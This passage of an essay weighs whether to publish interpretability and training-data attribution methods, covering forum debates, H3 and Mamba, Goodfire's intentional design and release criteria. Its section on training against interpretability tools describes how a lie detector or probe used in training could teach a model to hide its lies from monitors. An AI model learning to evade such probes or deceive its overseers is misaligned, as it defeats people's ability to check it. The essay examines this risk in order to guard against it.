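The number of people in each group matters more for recruitment. If ten people move from the larger group in the example to the smaller one, the smaller grows by 10 per cent and the larger shrinks by 0.1 per cent. A field attracts such people by publishing. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC note that newcomers often cannot see documents that circulate privately, that academic careers depend on publications, and that conference papers introduce a field to people who had not heard of it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who contributed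 an opinion to their post, wanted a large field that included academics who were excited about capabilities. He accepted that "do no harm" was too high a standard for such a field.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and thinks interpretability has a better chance if the whole scientific community takes part. He asks for many more academic and independent researchers to join, and points out that much of the work does not need huge computing resources. He doesn't discuss which methods companies should publish, although outsiders can hardly build on methods they have never seen. He also says that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, which would give the company a reason to keep some of its work private.

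The recruitment argument is weaker for attribution than for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher who leaves architecture design to study a model's circuits has probably moved away from capabilities work, but one who leaves to study attribution may still work on capabilities by choosing data that raises benchmark scores. Most of the data-selection methods for language models in the survey by Deng and colleagues have this aim. A larger attribution field would help safety relative to capabilities only if enough of its members worked on safety questions.

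### Improvement through use

The forum writer 1a3orn expected interpretability to mature as a set of tools, more like the early motor car or PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building neural networks. 1a3orn thought that people who favour secrecy mistakenly picture a theoretical subject that one great insight will solve, and a small group could perhaps keep such an insight to itself without losing much. Thousands of people improved PyTorch by complaining about it, correcting its documentation, adding options or rewriting components. A tool that only a few trusted colleagues can use gets very little of this help.

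1a3orn expected openness to speed up capabilities and accepted this. 1a3orn preferred a world five years on where everyone had tools to look inside their models easily, even if capabilities were six months further ahead, to a world without such tools.

Attribution suits this argument well because much of the difficulty lies in the engineering. Quirke and colleagues built Bergson for that reason, and because several leading methods had no open-source code. Their version of MAGIC, which differentiates through a whole training run, shows how outsiders can improve a published technique. MAGIC works backwards through the run and needs the model's state at every step, but storing every state would take too much disk space. For a run of N steps, the original scheme keeps about log N states and recomputes the rest, which takes computation proportional to N log N. Quirke and colleagues added a second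 scheme that keeps about √N states and needs computation proportional only to N. Ignoring constant factors, a run of 10,000 steps would keep about 100 states instead of about 13, and would need roughly a thirteenth of the computation. Users with plenty of disk space and few processors can now choose the second scheme.

Someone selecting data for a stronger model could make the same saving. 1a3orn would prefer a world where people look inside their models to improve them, so ordinary use of the tools would bring some gain in capabilities. The gain may be larger for attribution, since Quirke and colleagues list curating training data among its applications, along with debugging unwanted behaviour. 1a3orn was writing about interpretability tools in general and chose the six-month figure for the sake of argument. Someone could accept the reasoning and still reject the trade if they thought attribution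 would bring capabilities forward by two years, or that few developers would use it to look for problems.

The argument also supports releasing code more strongly than other kinds of release. Users can improve code that they can run and change, but they can do much less with a website of finished results, such as the one Google released for TrackStar, or with a commercial platform whose code they cannot see.

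### Outside scrutiny

Auditors, academics and the public cannot check what a developer says about its training data if they have neither the data nor the tools to search it. Liu gave this kind of reason for Ai2's OLMoTrace, writing that the institute wanted researchers, developers and the public to be able to inspect where and how a model may have learned to produce particular word sequences.

Developers often claim that their models can do mathematics, and one of Liu's examples concerns this claim. An Ai2 model correctly evaluated a binomial coefficient (the number of ways to choose a few items from a larger set) while working on a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found the whole expression several times in the training data, so the model could have memorised it. Someone who saw only the answer might have assumed the model had worked it out. The match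 gives an outsider reason to test the model on an expression that isn't in the data, though it doesn't prove memorisation.

Liu also suggests using the tool to check facts. In another example, ten training documents contained the same sentence as the model's answer. A reader who confirms that the documents come from trustworthy sources can be more confident in the answer. Leaving this check to the reader is right, since ten web pages may all have copied the same mistake.

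Open publication lets outsiders examine attribution methods as well as models. Chang and colleagues did not report a linear datamodeling score for TrackStar, so Quirke and colleagues wrote their own version and measured one. They fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on different subsets. TrackStar scored 0.184, below EK-FAC at 0.257 and SOURCE at 0.387. Because the test used a small model and heavily compressed gradients, it doesn't show how accurate Google's scores were for its eight-billion-parameter model, but it gives people choosing between the methods a comparison that Google's paper lacks.

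This episode is stronger evidence for publishing methods than for publishing code, because a determined group was able to rebuild TrackStar from the equations alone. But the first open-source version appeared in 2026, about two years after Google's paper, and Google could have saved others that work by releasing its own code.

Hobbhahn and LawrenceC also expected publication to improve research because researchers take more care to explain their work and check their findings when they know others will read it, and readers can point out what the authors missed. For example, Li and colleagues ran critical tests after Anthropic's 2023 study.

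However, tools are of limited use for scrutiny without data. OLMoTrace needs the full training data, and MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints, which the developers of models such as Llama and Qwen did not release. An outsider who wants to check a claim about a closed model's pre-training data would gain little from another open library. Access to the data would help, and a developer could give that to an auditor in confidence, along with its own attribution tools. The need for scrutiny is therefore a strong reason to give some outsiders access to the data, but a weaker reason to publish every tool.

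The people who build open tools do not publish everything either. In one case study, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text related to biological hazards and used MAGIC to find the individual tokens that most improved its score on a biosecurity test. They released the library but withheld the final products of that experiment. In their ethics statement, they explain that their purpose was to help developers filter, rewrite or give less weight to hazardous text, and that the final model was no more capable than existing unfiltered ones. They do not discuss in the statement whether the library could help someone train a stronger model.

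### The track record

Capability spillover is less of a concern if research into how models work has rarely made them stronger. One participant in the forum debate said that such research had had almost no effect on capabilities so far, and challenged critics to name a substantial state-of-the-art advance that it had decisively influenced.

A critic replied with the example of Hyena, a language-model design that builds on an earlier one called H3. H3's designers said that Anthropic's research on induction heads had inspired them. An induction head is a part of a model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model repeat whatever came next. Standard language models use attention, which compares every token in a text with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In H3, according to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, it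 grows only as n log n, where n is the number of tokens. For a text of 100,000 tokens, n² is about 6,000 times larger than n log n, though constant factors make the practical saving smaller.

Hobbhahn and LawrenceC knew of two capabilities papers motivated by work on interpreting particular networks, and the papers' writers confirmed the connection. Apart from those, they thought this work had led to very few capability gains that would not have happened anyway, and that most advances had come from broad ideas combined with trial and error.

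LawrenceC again defended interpretability's record in the discussion of the H3 case study. Researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but as far as LawrenceC knew, none had contributed to state-of-the-art models or continued to help as models grew. LawrenceC attributed this to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that methods that make good use of more computing power usually overtake methods that rely on structure designed by people. LawrenceC still did not conclude that researchers should publish everything, because so few advances of any kind last that each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect.

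The inventors of Mamba, a later design in the same line of work, also named interpretability as an inspiration. In *LawrenceC's Shortform*, LawrenceC called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities. Nanda, among others, had argued earlier that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, but LawrenceC now said that this argument "feels substantially weaker". Interpretability still seemed to deserve only a small part of the credit, because researchers had long studied how models perform on toy tasks.

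In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts defends interpretability against the view that it has achieved little, and lists cases where it improved models. Induction heads led to better alternatives to attention, and the discovery of register tokens improved image models. As early as 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining a network's decisions to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. These cases refute the claim that no state-of-the-art advance has ever come from interpretability research. They don't show how much recent progress depended on it, and none of them involves training-data attribution.

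Interpretability's small contribution to capabilities is also less reassuring if its contribution to safety has been just as small. One commenter on the H3 case study said that interpretability had produced as few lasting improvements in alignment as in capabilities. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC suspected that the two would rise together, because a tool that gives better insight into a model is more useful for both. Lucius, another researcher they consulted, attributed the lack of capability gains to how poor the tools still were. If that is right, the record so far comes from an immature field, and it would stop being a good guide to capability gains at about the time the tools became valuable for safety.

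There are stronger reasons to doubt that the record carries over to attribution. Before a discovery about circuits can improve a model, somebody has to turn it into an idea for a new design, train a network to test the idea, and find that it still helps at a larger scale. Most ideas fail somewhere along the way. A developer can act on an attribution ranking at once, without inventing anything first, though the ranking may be inaccurate or no better than a filter that takes little compute.

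Stephen Casper, who also gave an opinion for the 2023 post, observed that techniques for making networks easier to interpret often make them perform worse, which might make publishing these techniques especially important. Attribution doesn't inherently reduce performance, since it scores the training data without changing the model.

Nanda opposed secrecy and told newcomers to worry less about spillover, but he thought it was worth asking before publishing whether the result would help a capabilities researcher directly without adding to anyone's understanding of models. Much research on circuits probably would not do this, but attribution research easily can, because a developer can train on the highest-scoring tenth of a data set without reading any of the documents.

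## The case for holding work back

People who want to hold interpretability research back mostly accept that it has done little for AI capabilities so far, but they worry about its effect on them once it works well. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expressed this worry in the title of a 2023 forum post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*.

### Soares's closed network

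Soares supports interpretability research and thinks it is some of the best work that many people can do in small steps. But he asks researchers to keep their work closed if it gives them understanding that could significantly advance the capabilities frontier (the most capable systems anyone can build). He would like them to share such work freely within a network that spans organisations, whose members commit not to use what they learn to push the frontier.

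In 2023 he guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights. He also thought that it needed to grow, and that keeping its work private would hinder that. But he expected a field successful enough to change humanity's prospects to lead to serious capability improvements before it made anyone safe, so it would have to go private before then.

Soares concedes that sharing insights less widely slows research. He also accepts that publishing could in principle bring dangerous AI sooner and still improve the odds of surviving it, though he suspects that it doesn't in practice. He thinks it matters much more to keep direct capabilities research private, and that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start there. He offers no good solution and leaves researchers to weigh the pros and cons themselves.

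The disagreement is about whether keeping an insight within the network would slow safety research less than it slows capabilities research. If it would, secrecy is better than publishing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety researchers need another 20 years and dangerous AI is 15 years away, a shortfall of five years. Publishing an insight saves safety researchers two years and capabilities researchers one, so the shortfall drops to four years. Sharing it only within the network saves capabilities researchers nothing. If it still saves safety researchers a year and a half, the shortfall drops to three and a half years, and secrecy is better. If it saves them only six months, the shortfall is four and a half years, and publishing is better. Soares does not estimate how much secrecy would slow either kind of research.

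### One tech tree

One participant in the 2023 debate about publishing thought that interpretability good enough for serious progress on alignment would also make AI much more capable. The participant had in mind a tool that could explain AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, so fully that a programmer could write the same algorithm by hand without a neural network. The participant thought weaker tools were probably safe to publish but wouldn't do much for alignment.

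On this view, alignment and capabilities research depend on the same discoveries, just as reactors and bombs both depend on quantum mechanics. Understanding a network helps people align it about as much as it helps them make it more capable. Some insights may favour one side slightly, but researchers would often learn which side only years after publication. The participant also thought that aiming a powerful system was probably harder than building one, so anyone who solved alignment would have worked out most of how to build strong AI along the way.

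But a fixed ratio of safety gains to capability gains is not enough to justify secrecy. In the example above, each published insight helps safety twice as much as capabilities, so publishing it reduces the shortfall. The argument for secrecy works if the ratio is close to one. If each insight saves both groups a year, the five-year shortfall never shrinks and dangerous AI arrives sooner. The participant gave no evidence for any particular ratio.

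Others doubted that researchers are so bad at telling whether an insight helps alignment or capabilities. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recommended studying questions aimed at alignment, such as what a model values, and reporting only the results that bear on them. The commenter expected open-ended study of how models work to produce mostly capability gains, because those are easier to find. Another participant replied that targeted work is good at solving its chosen problem, but ambitious work is more likely to help with problems nobody knew existed.

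### From induction heads to Nemotron

H3, a design inspired by research on induction heads, is the usual example of interpretability helping capabilities. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tasks to find out why designs without attention were worse at language. In the induction-head task, a model reads a string of letters in which a special marker appears once and then again at the end, and it must output the letter that followed the marker the first time. In the other task, associative recall, it must output the number that followed a given letter.

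Attention solved both tasks, but the earlier alternatives did not. Fu and colleagues concluded that the alternatives could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens across a text, and they designed H3 to do both. They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and compared their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better).

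| Layer | Induction-head task | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (earlier design) | 6.8% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention throughout | 100% | 20.6 | – |

On its own, H3 was 3 points better than the earlier design and close to attention. But when each model included two attention layers, H3's lead shrank to 0.2 points, even though the earlier design had barely beaten chance (5 per cent) on the induction-head task. At this small scale, a team that had never heard of induction heads could have gained nearly as much by adding two attention layers to the earlier design.

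In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended the set of toy tasks and used it to design Hyena, a successor to H3. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched the perplexity of a Transformer, the standard attention-based design, with 20 per cent less training computation.

The forum user who wrote the case study on H3 and Hyena thought the two papers would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. The example still made the user take the downsides of publishing more seriously, because it showed that better understanding can advance capabilities as well as safety. The user remained undecided about publishing, which seemed both risky and extremely valuable.

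The prediction about architecture looks less secure now. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) combined H3's design with a standard Transformer component, and used the induction-head task as one of two guides to what the new design should be able to do. NVIDIA later built large models mostly out of Mamba's successor, Mamba-2. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), these models keep only a few attention layers because attention stores a growing record of the text during generation, while a Mamba-2 layer stores a fixed amount. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a version with 550 billion parameters. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports that a 120-billion-parameter model produced text 2.34 times as fast as a Qwen model of similar size. NVIDIA compared whole systems, so the Mamba layers may account for only part of the speedup.

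H3's descendants have therefore reached a large scale, but it's hard to say how much interpretability contributed to this. Fu and colleagues took associative recall from earlier work, and both H3 and Mamba also needed new algorithms to run fast on real chips. The example is better evidence that interpretability can inspire useful designs than that withholding the induction-head research would have delayed them by much.

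### Why attribution may be a stronger case

About three and a half years passed between H3 and the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron. If safety researchers can use an interpretability result sooner than that, they get a head start even if it is published. The head start is smaller for attribution, because developers can act on a ranking of training data immediately. Soares and the others in this debate were writing about interpretability in general, so applying their arguments to attribution is an inference, but two of the arguments are stronger when applied this way.

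Two arguments for holding back interpretability research apply more strongly to attribution methods. The first is about the proportion of safety to capability benefits. Researchers can't be sure how a discovery about circuits will be used, but they know before publishing an attribution method that it can serve both purposes. Aiming the research at alignment also gives less protection, because a reader can apply the method to capabilities just by changing the query. The second is Soares's argument about timing. He expected dangerous insights to come late, once the field was much more successful, but a developer can use attribution to choose training data while the field is still immature. The strength of both arguments depends on how much attribution measurably improves training.

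### Intentional design

In February 2026, Goodfire proposed using interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example. Its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, laid out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He compares moving from ordinary training to "intentional design" to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

McGrath's example is a text in which the speaker does simple maths while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also learns to talk like a pirate. To see these lessons separately, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, each of which researchers can label with a concept. For each feature it computes

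feature score = average over tokens of (feature's activation × feature's direction · gradient),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the activations. Suppose that at one token the gradient is (3, 4), the maths feature points along (1, 0) with an activation of 2, and the pirate feature points along (0, 1) with an activation of 1. Ignoring signs, the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 for maths and 1 × 4 = 4 for pirate speech. Unlike an influence function, this calculation starts from an example and lists the concepts it would affect, so a developer can use it before the model has learned anything from the example.

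McGrath says that deleting the pirate part of the gradient, which leaves (3, 0), eventually fails because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. He says other algorithms can select what a model learns without working against the training process, but the essay does not describe one in detail.

McGrath has two aims for intentional design. The first is sample efficiency, or learning more from each piece of feedback. An expert's written comment contains much more information than a score or a choice between two answers, but most training methods discard the extra information. With intentional design, a comment such as "stop talking like a pirate" would directly change the relevant parts of the model. McGrath expects a "dramatically better return to scale" from the approach. The second aim is alignment. A language model with a written constitution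 could review what the main model was about to learn from each example and select what to keep.

McGrath says that the same approach makes both possible, which is close to what the one-tech-tree argument predicts. Goodfire's earlier essay, *On optimism for interpretability*, described a similar pairing for data, in which tools trace bad behaviour to sets of training examples and then help to fix it.

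### Training on the test

Many critics of intentional design worried more about losing a way to check models than about sample efficiency. Some researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent test, for instance to find out whether a model that behaves well is lying. If developers train a model to pass the test, passing it may no longer mean much.

Suppose a lie detector catches 90 of every 100 lies, and a developer penalises the model whenever the detector goes off. When the alarms stop, the developer can't tell from the detector whether the model has stopped lying or is telling lies the detector misses. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes two well-known statements of the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and Zvi Mowshowitz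 called training of this kind "the Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025.

McGrath accepts that this tension is real. He suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools used during training must use little compute because they run constantly, so sparse autoencoders would suit that job. A developer needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once before releasing it, so it can use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate the model at length. But he admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others too. He calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

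Goodfire does have some evidence that a tool can still work after a model has been trained on its output. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of the company's leaders, describes its first proof of concept, a probe that detects hallucinations and helps train the model to avoid them. The probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training cannot evade it by changing its own activations, though it could still learn to write text that misleads the copy. McGrath reports that the method reduced hallucinations over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model. However, hallucination is a convenient test case, and a model that was trying to deceive its developers might behave differently.

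Neel Nanda defends this line of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether measures taken from inside the model are worse. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a test. He is more worried about probes that developers keep retraining as the model changes, because this might eventually teach the model to represent things in ways no probe can read. He thinks frontier laboratories are unlikely to adopt such methods soon, because changing their training systems would take so much work.

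One commenter disagreed about how much work was involved, and thought that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days. Another expected laboratories to adopt any method that improved their models unless someone had already shown that it taught the models to hide things, which would wrongly put the burden of proof on those who suspect harm. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily test for this. They would need to know how the method works, which is a reason to publish it.

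Byrnes agrees with the critics about large language models but sees a possible exception in the human brain. He argues that rewards change what a person wants without directly rewriting what the person believes, so they don't cause beliefs to become hidden from whatever system reads them. A commenter on his post suggested something similar for AI. When a probe detects that a model is lying, developers would train the model on documents that encourage honesty, perhaps chosen with influence functions.

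Using attribution to remove training data could make it less reliable as a check in much the same way, though the sources do not discuss this. If a developer deletes the documents that a method ranks highest for deception, retrains, and runs the same method again, a clean result could mean either that the cause is gone or that the method never detected it. The developer would need a behavioural test or a different kind of attribution to tell which.

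The debate also showed how hard it is to rely on commitments like those in Soares's network. In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a critic said Goodfire's new $150 million in funding would probably make interpretability harder, because the company planned to train against its own measurements. McGrath answered that he would endorse the technique for a frontier training run only with a strong solution to the testing problem, and that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. He thought leading laboratories were unlikely customers because they could build the technique themselves. But he would not promise never to sell to them, since Goodfire might want to offer them monitoring tools, or techniques that help alignment with a small, limited gain in capabilities. The critic welcomed his answers but still could not see how else investors expected to make money, and pointed out that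 a laboratory could buy the company.

### What secrecy costs

Soares's network has to be large to do much for safety, but each added member makes a leak more likely. If each member has a one per cent chance of leaking an insight in a given year, a network of 10 has about a 10 per cent chance of a leak, and a network of 100 has about a 63 per cent chance. One reader of his post suggested confidentiality agreements, a central list of trusted people and a forum off the public internet, and accepted that these would make research less efficient. Such a list favours people the members already know. A student or an independent researcher would have to earn the members' trust without having seen the work the field considers most important. Keeping work closed also slows safety research because it loses the corrections and improvements that outside users make.

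Another commenter on Soares's post argued that if researchers who worry about alignment hold back and the rest do not, the fastest progress will come from teams that prefer sharing and believe capable systems will be aligned by default. Soares's advice to start by holding back direct capabilities research makes this worse unless the less worried teams follow it too.

Secrecy achieves least when someone else is about to find the same thing. In the earlier example, keeping an insight private kept it from capabilities researchers for a year. If a rival would have published it a month later, secrecy keeps it from them for only that month. Safety researchers outside the network also go without it for that month, and may lose the help of the people who had the idea first. This is a serious objection to withholding attribution methods, because outsiders have already rebuilt leading ones from published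 equations.

A participant in the 2023 debate argued that a physicist with good reason to think a nuclear fission result would help someone build a bomb should consider keeping it private, but that withholding physics in general because it might somehow lead to a bomb would achieve almost nothing. By that standard, a researcher who has ranked a public data set by its effect on a programming benchmark has a specific reason to hesitate before publishing, while one who has found a slightly better way to compress gradients has much less reason to.

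## The case for deciding release by release

In March 2023 a forum user asked Anthropic how it decided which research to publish. The company had just divided its work into capabilities research, which it generally kept private, and two kinds of alignment research, which it generally published. The user thought these categories were too coarse. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, counted as alignment research but also had commercial value. The user also pointed to Hyena, a model architecture that Anthropic's interpretability papers had helped inspire.

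Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of its leading interpretability researchers, replied that the company regarded no research area as "blanket safe to publish". For each release, it weighed the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities. Difficult cases went to a formal review for information hazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. Under this policy, Anthropic does not exempt attribution papers because they are safety research, and it may publish one but not another.

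### What outsiders cannot check

Olah declined to say what Anthropic regards as safe to publish, because he thought a detailed public discussion would be irresponsible. His concern is reasonable, since other people would learn where to look from a list of the findings that worry Anthropic. But without the criteria, outsiders don't know how much capability risk the company accepts for a given safety benefit, who carries out the review or how often it has stopped a paper. They see only the work that passed, such as the influence-function study Anthropic published five months after Olah's reply.

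Anthropic's later statements are about evidence of its models' risks, not about publishing research methods. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to publish risk reports with some redactions, partly to protect details of its training methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is kept private because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training. When Anthropic leaves out information about training data, readers can't tell whether it is protecting the public or its lead over competitors.

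In another forum discussion, one participant suggested that Anthropic show its internal policies to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion on them. An Anthropic employee had pointed out that a policy document means little unless staff follow it. An auditor of the publication policy would therefore need to see some actual decisions, including papers that Anthropic withheld.

### Criteria from the 2023 debate

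Hobbhahn and LawrenceC also rejected a general rule in their April 2023 post on publishing interpretability research. They thought the decision should depend mainly on how easily a finding advances alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities.

They saw several ways interpretability could make models stronger. A researcher might discover an improvement directly, or inspire someone else's design, as the induction-head research did. A researcher might also build a tool that lets developers test changes faster. For example, developers fine-tuning a model to have a certain property would progress faster if they could reliably detect whether the model had learned it. Attribution methods are mostly tools of this kind.

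Hobbhahn and LawrenceC considered foundational insights the riskiest to publish, since these could change how developers design or train networks. They were less worried about methods for detecting what a model represents, and saw very little risk in further evidence for a known result, such as another example of a circuit. They also asked researchers to consider whom they wanted to reach. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community working on similar problems, while most machine-learning researchers care more about capabilities. The post therefore ranks ways of sharing by the size of the audience:

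1. Send a private document to a small circle of trusted people.
2. Post it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment.
3. Put a paper on a public preprint server, the least that academics usually expect.
4. Submit the paper to a major conference, which has the widest and most varied audience.

Hobbhahn and LawrenceC recommended starting with the trusted circle if the work could greatly advance capabilities, and publishing widely if it couldn't. The public options differ less than the ranking suggests, because anyone can read a forum post and, as they noted, posts sometimes go viral. Venue matters even less for an attribution library, which works equally well for everyone who downloads it, so the important decision for code is whether to make it public at all.

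According to the post, caution should be the default because nobody can take back a published idea, and five harmless minor papers are a poor guide to the risk of a major one. These points suggest that an organisation should spend most of its reviewing effort on a few potentially important releases and let routine ones through quickly.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, looked for better procedures in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology, where researchers have long worried about dual use. They recommend that AI laboratories complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each release and set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams.

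But a board can restrain only its own organisation. Suppose five groups have independently found a method that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because when any group can act alone, the group most optimistic about publishing decides the outcome for everyone. Groups can reduce the problem by consulting each other before they publish, but then they have to reveal what they have found.

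Two researchers whose opinions appear in the 2023 post thought the important decision came before publication, when choosing what to work on. Neel Nanda argued that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper agreed that it was often better to avoid such work, and wanted anyone who did it to have no financial stake in the outcome. AI companies can hardly meet Casper's condition when they study attribution, because they profit from better models.

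### The 2024 verdict on attribution

Cheng and colleagues made the most direct assessment of whether attribution reduces or increases large-scale risks from AI. They judged its effects on society, AI capabilities and alignment separately. They wrote the assessment in mid-2024, and it appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2025.

They expected attribution to bring only marginal benefits to society. It could reduce false statements by language models, help auditors examine training data and give creators a basis for royalties. But they could not identify any large-scale risk that it would be critical to addressing. Most threats to reliable public information, for instance, come from sources such as recommendation algorithms and polarised news, which attribution would not change.

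On capabilities, they expected "clear negatives" from more efficient training, but they also saw "substantial potential benefits" for alignment, perhaps comparable to those of mechanistic interpretability. They concluded that the overall answer depends on a reader's priorities, though they thought the alignment benefits would probably outweigh the negatives in the long run.

They assert this balance without measuring it, and they don't say how long the long run is. Their wording makes the harm sound more certain than the benefit, and they expect the harm sooner. If dangerous systems arrive before the alignment benefits do, a favourable long-run balance won't help. The comparison with mechanistic interpretability doesn't settle much either, since people disagree about that field's value for the same reasons.

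Their analysis of incentives is more useful for deciding about a particular release. They argued that AI laboratories already have good reasons to invest in attribution, and expected most to use it privately to improve their models. The laboratories also have reasons to deny the public access, because access would make it easier for authors to find copyright violations and for critics to hold the companies to account. Developers will therefore pay for attribution that improves models whether or not anyone publishes it. Outside scrutiny has fewer backers and may depend more on public tools.

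But Cheng and colleagues also found that several AI researchers they spoke to had not heard about recent advances in attribution. They thought that laboratory leaders might be underestimating it and that greater awareness could quickly bring in more investment. If so, an impressive result could speed up capabilities research by showing competitors that the approach works, even if the code stayed private.

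### What the release itself changes

The judgement that Olah described can be written as a comparison. Publishing is better than withholding if

safety gain × share due to the release > capability gain × share due to the release.

Each gain is the total effect of the method once everyone who wants it has it. The share is the part of that effect that would not happen without the release. Safety and capability gains need a common unit, such as the number of months by which each kind of research advances. The figures below are invented and describe two attribution methods that a laboratory might consider publishing.

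| | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Method A: total gain | 8 months | 10 months |
| Share due to the release | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| **Gain due to the release** | **4 months** | **1 month** |
| Method B: total gain | 8 months | 4 months |
| Share due to the release | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| **Gain due to the release** | **1 month** | **3 months** |

The laboratory should publish Method A, even though it helps capabilities more than safety. The leading developers have already built something similar and would gain little from its release, while safety researchers at universities could not have built it. Method B helps safety twice as much as capabilities, but most of the safety researchers who could use it work for large developers that already have their own version. The laboratory should withhold it because its release would mainly help smaller companies train stronger models.

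The shares can differ because the people who use a method for safety have different data, money and skills from those who use it for capabilities. A well-funded developer might rebuild a method from a rumour in three months, while an academic group might need two years. Developers can also always run attribution on their own training data, whereas an outsider investigating a developer's model first needs that developer's data.

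Goodfire's study of preference training produced a safety result that depended on data and tools Ai2 had released. Outsiders couldn't have done the same study with preference data that a developer kept secret. Ai2's decision to publish therefore deserves much of the credit for the safety finding. Its contribution to any capability gain is harder to estimate, because that depends on what preference data developers had besides Ai2's.

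Nobody can observe what would have happened without a release, so both shares are guesses. People at a laboratory know what their own tools can do, but often not what their competitors have. They may also overestimate how far ahead they are, which would make both shares look larger than they are. Even so, the comparison shows which facts are worth finding out before a release, such as who already has an equivalent tool and how long others would take to build one.

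The comparison also gives equal weight to the harm from a month of progress in capabilities and the benefit from a month of progress in safety. A reviewer who expects more capable AI to bring large medical benefits would count the capability gain as less harmful, while one who thinks catastrophe is close would count it as more harmful, so they could disagree about whether to publish even if they agreed on every number in the table.

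### Delay and trusted groups

Wasil and colleagues stress that a laboratory can choose what to share, with whom and when. Some of these choices could keep much of the safety gain while reducing the capability gain.

One option is to publish later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to allow time for problems to be fixed before publishing their findings. Delay works well for a flaw in a safeguard, because repairing the flaw removes most of the danger. But an attribution method has no flaw to repair, and it will be just as useful for training stronger models after the delay. Waiting helps only if safety researchers use the method in the meantime or its developers learn something that improves their decision about release.

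Wasil and colleagues note that a laboratory can reverse a decision to withhold information but not a decision to release it. Safety researchers can't recover the time lost to a delay either, so the value of waiting depends on how much benefit would be lost. Suppose a method has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If waiting a year would reveal which case is true but lose 30 per cent of the benefit, the laboratory could publish only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. If waiting would lose 90 per cent of the benefit, its expected value falls to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the laboratory should publish now.

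Another option is to share work only with trusted groups, as Soares and the 2023 post both suggest. One supporter was asked how this would work across several organisations. They admitted that they mainly had a single research group in mind and had no good answer for independent researchers. They also suggested invitation-only workshops as a safer way to recruit than publicity. Wasil and colleagues propose that laboratories store findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamps could later prove who made a discovery first, which would remove one reason to publish quickly, but they wouldn't help a student who needs a public paper to get a job.

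### Queries without the raw data

A developer could also let outsiders ask which data influenced an answer without releasing the dataset. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the service could return only passages the developer is free to share, such as text from Wikipedia, or name the source of each passage without showing the text. They thought a combination of the two was the most likely form of public access if laboratories ever wanted to offer it. Developers have reasons to withhold the rest of the data, which may include licensed books or users' conversations, expose them to lawsuits or reveal how they choose their data.

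A tracing service that leaves out private passages can mislead its users. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the five most influential passages are private, and the sixth comes from Wikipedia. The service would list Wikipedia first, and the user might blame the wrong source. The service could reduce this problem by reporting how much of the total influence it had hidden. Naming the private sources would fill the gap, but users couldn't judge whether a passage explains the answer without reading it.

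Hiding the text doesn't prevent people from using the service to improve models either. Someone could submit questions from a programming benchmark, note which websites keep appearing at the top of the results and collect more data from them. The developer could restrict or monitor queries, but it would then have to decide which questions are legitimate, and a critic investigating the developer might find that hard to accept.

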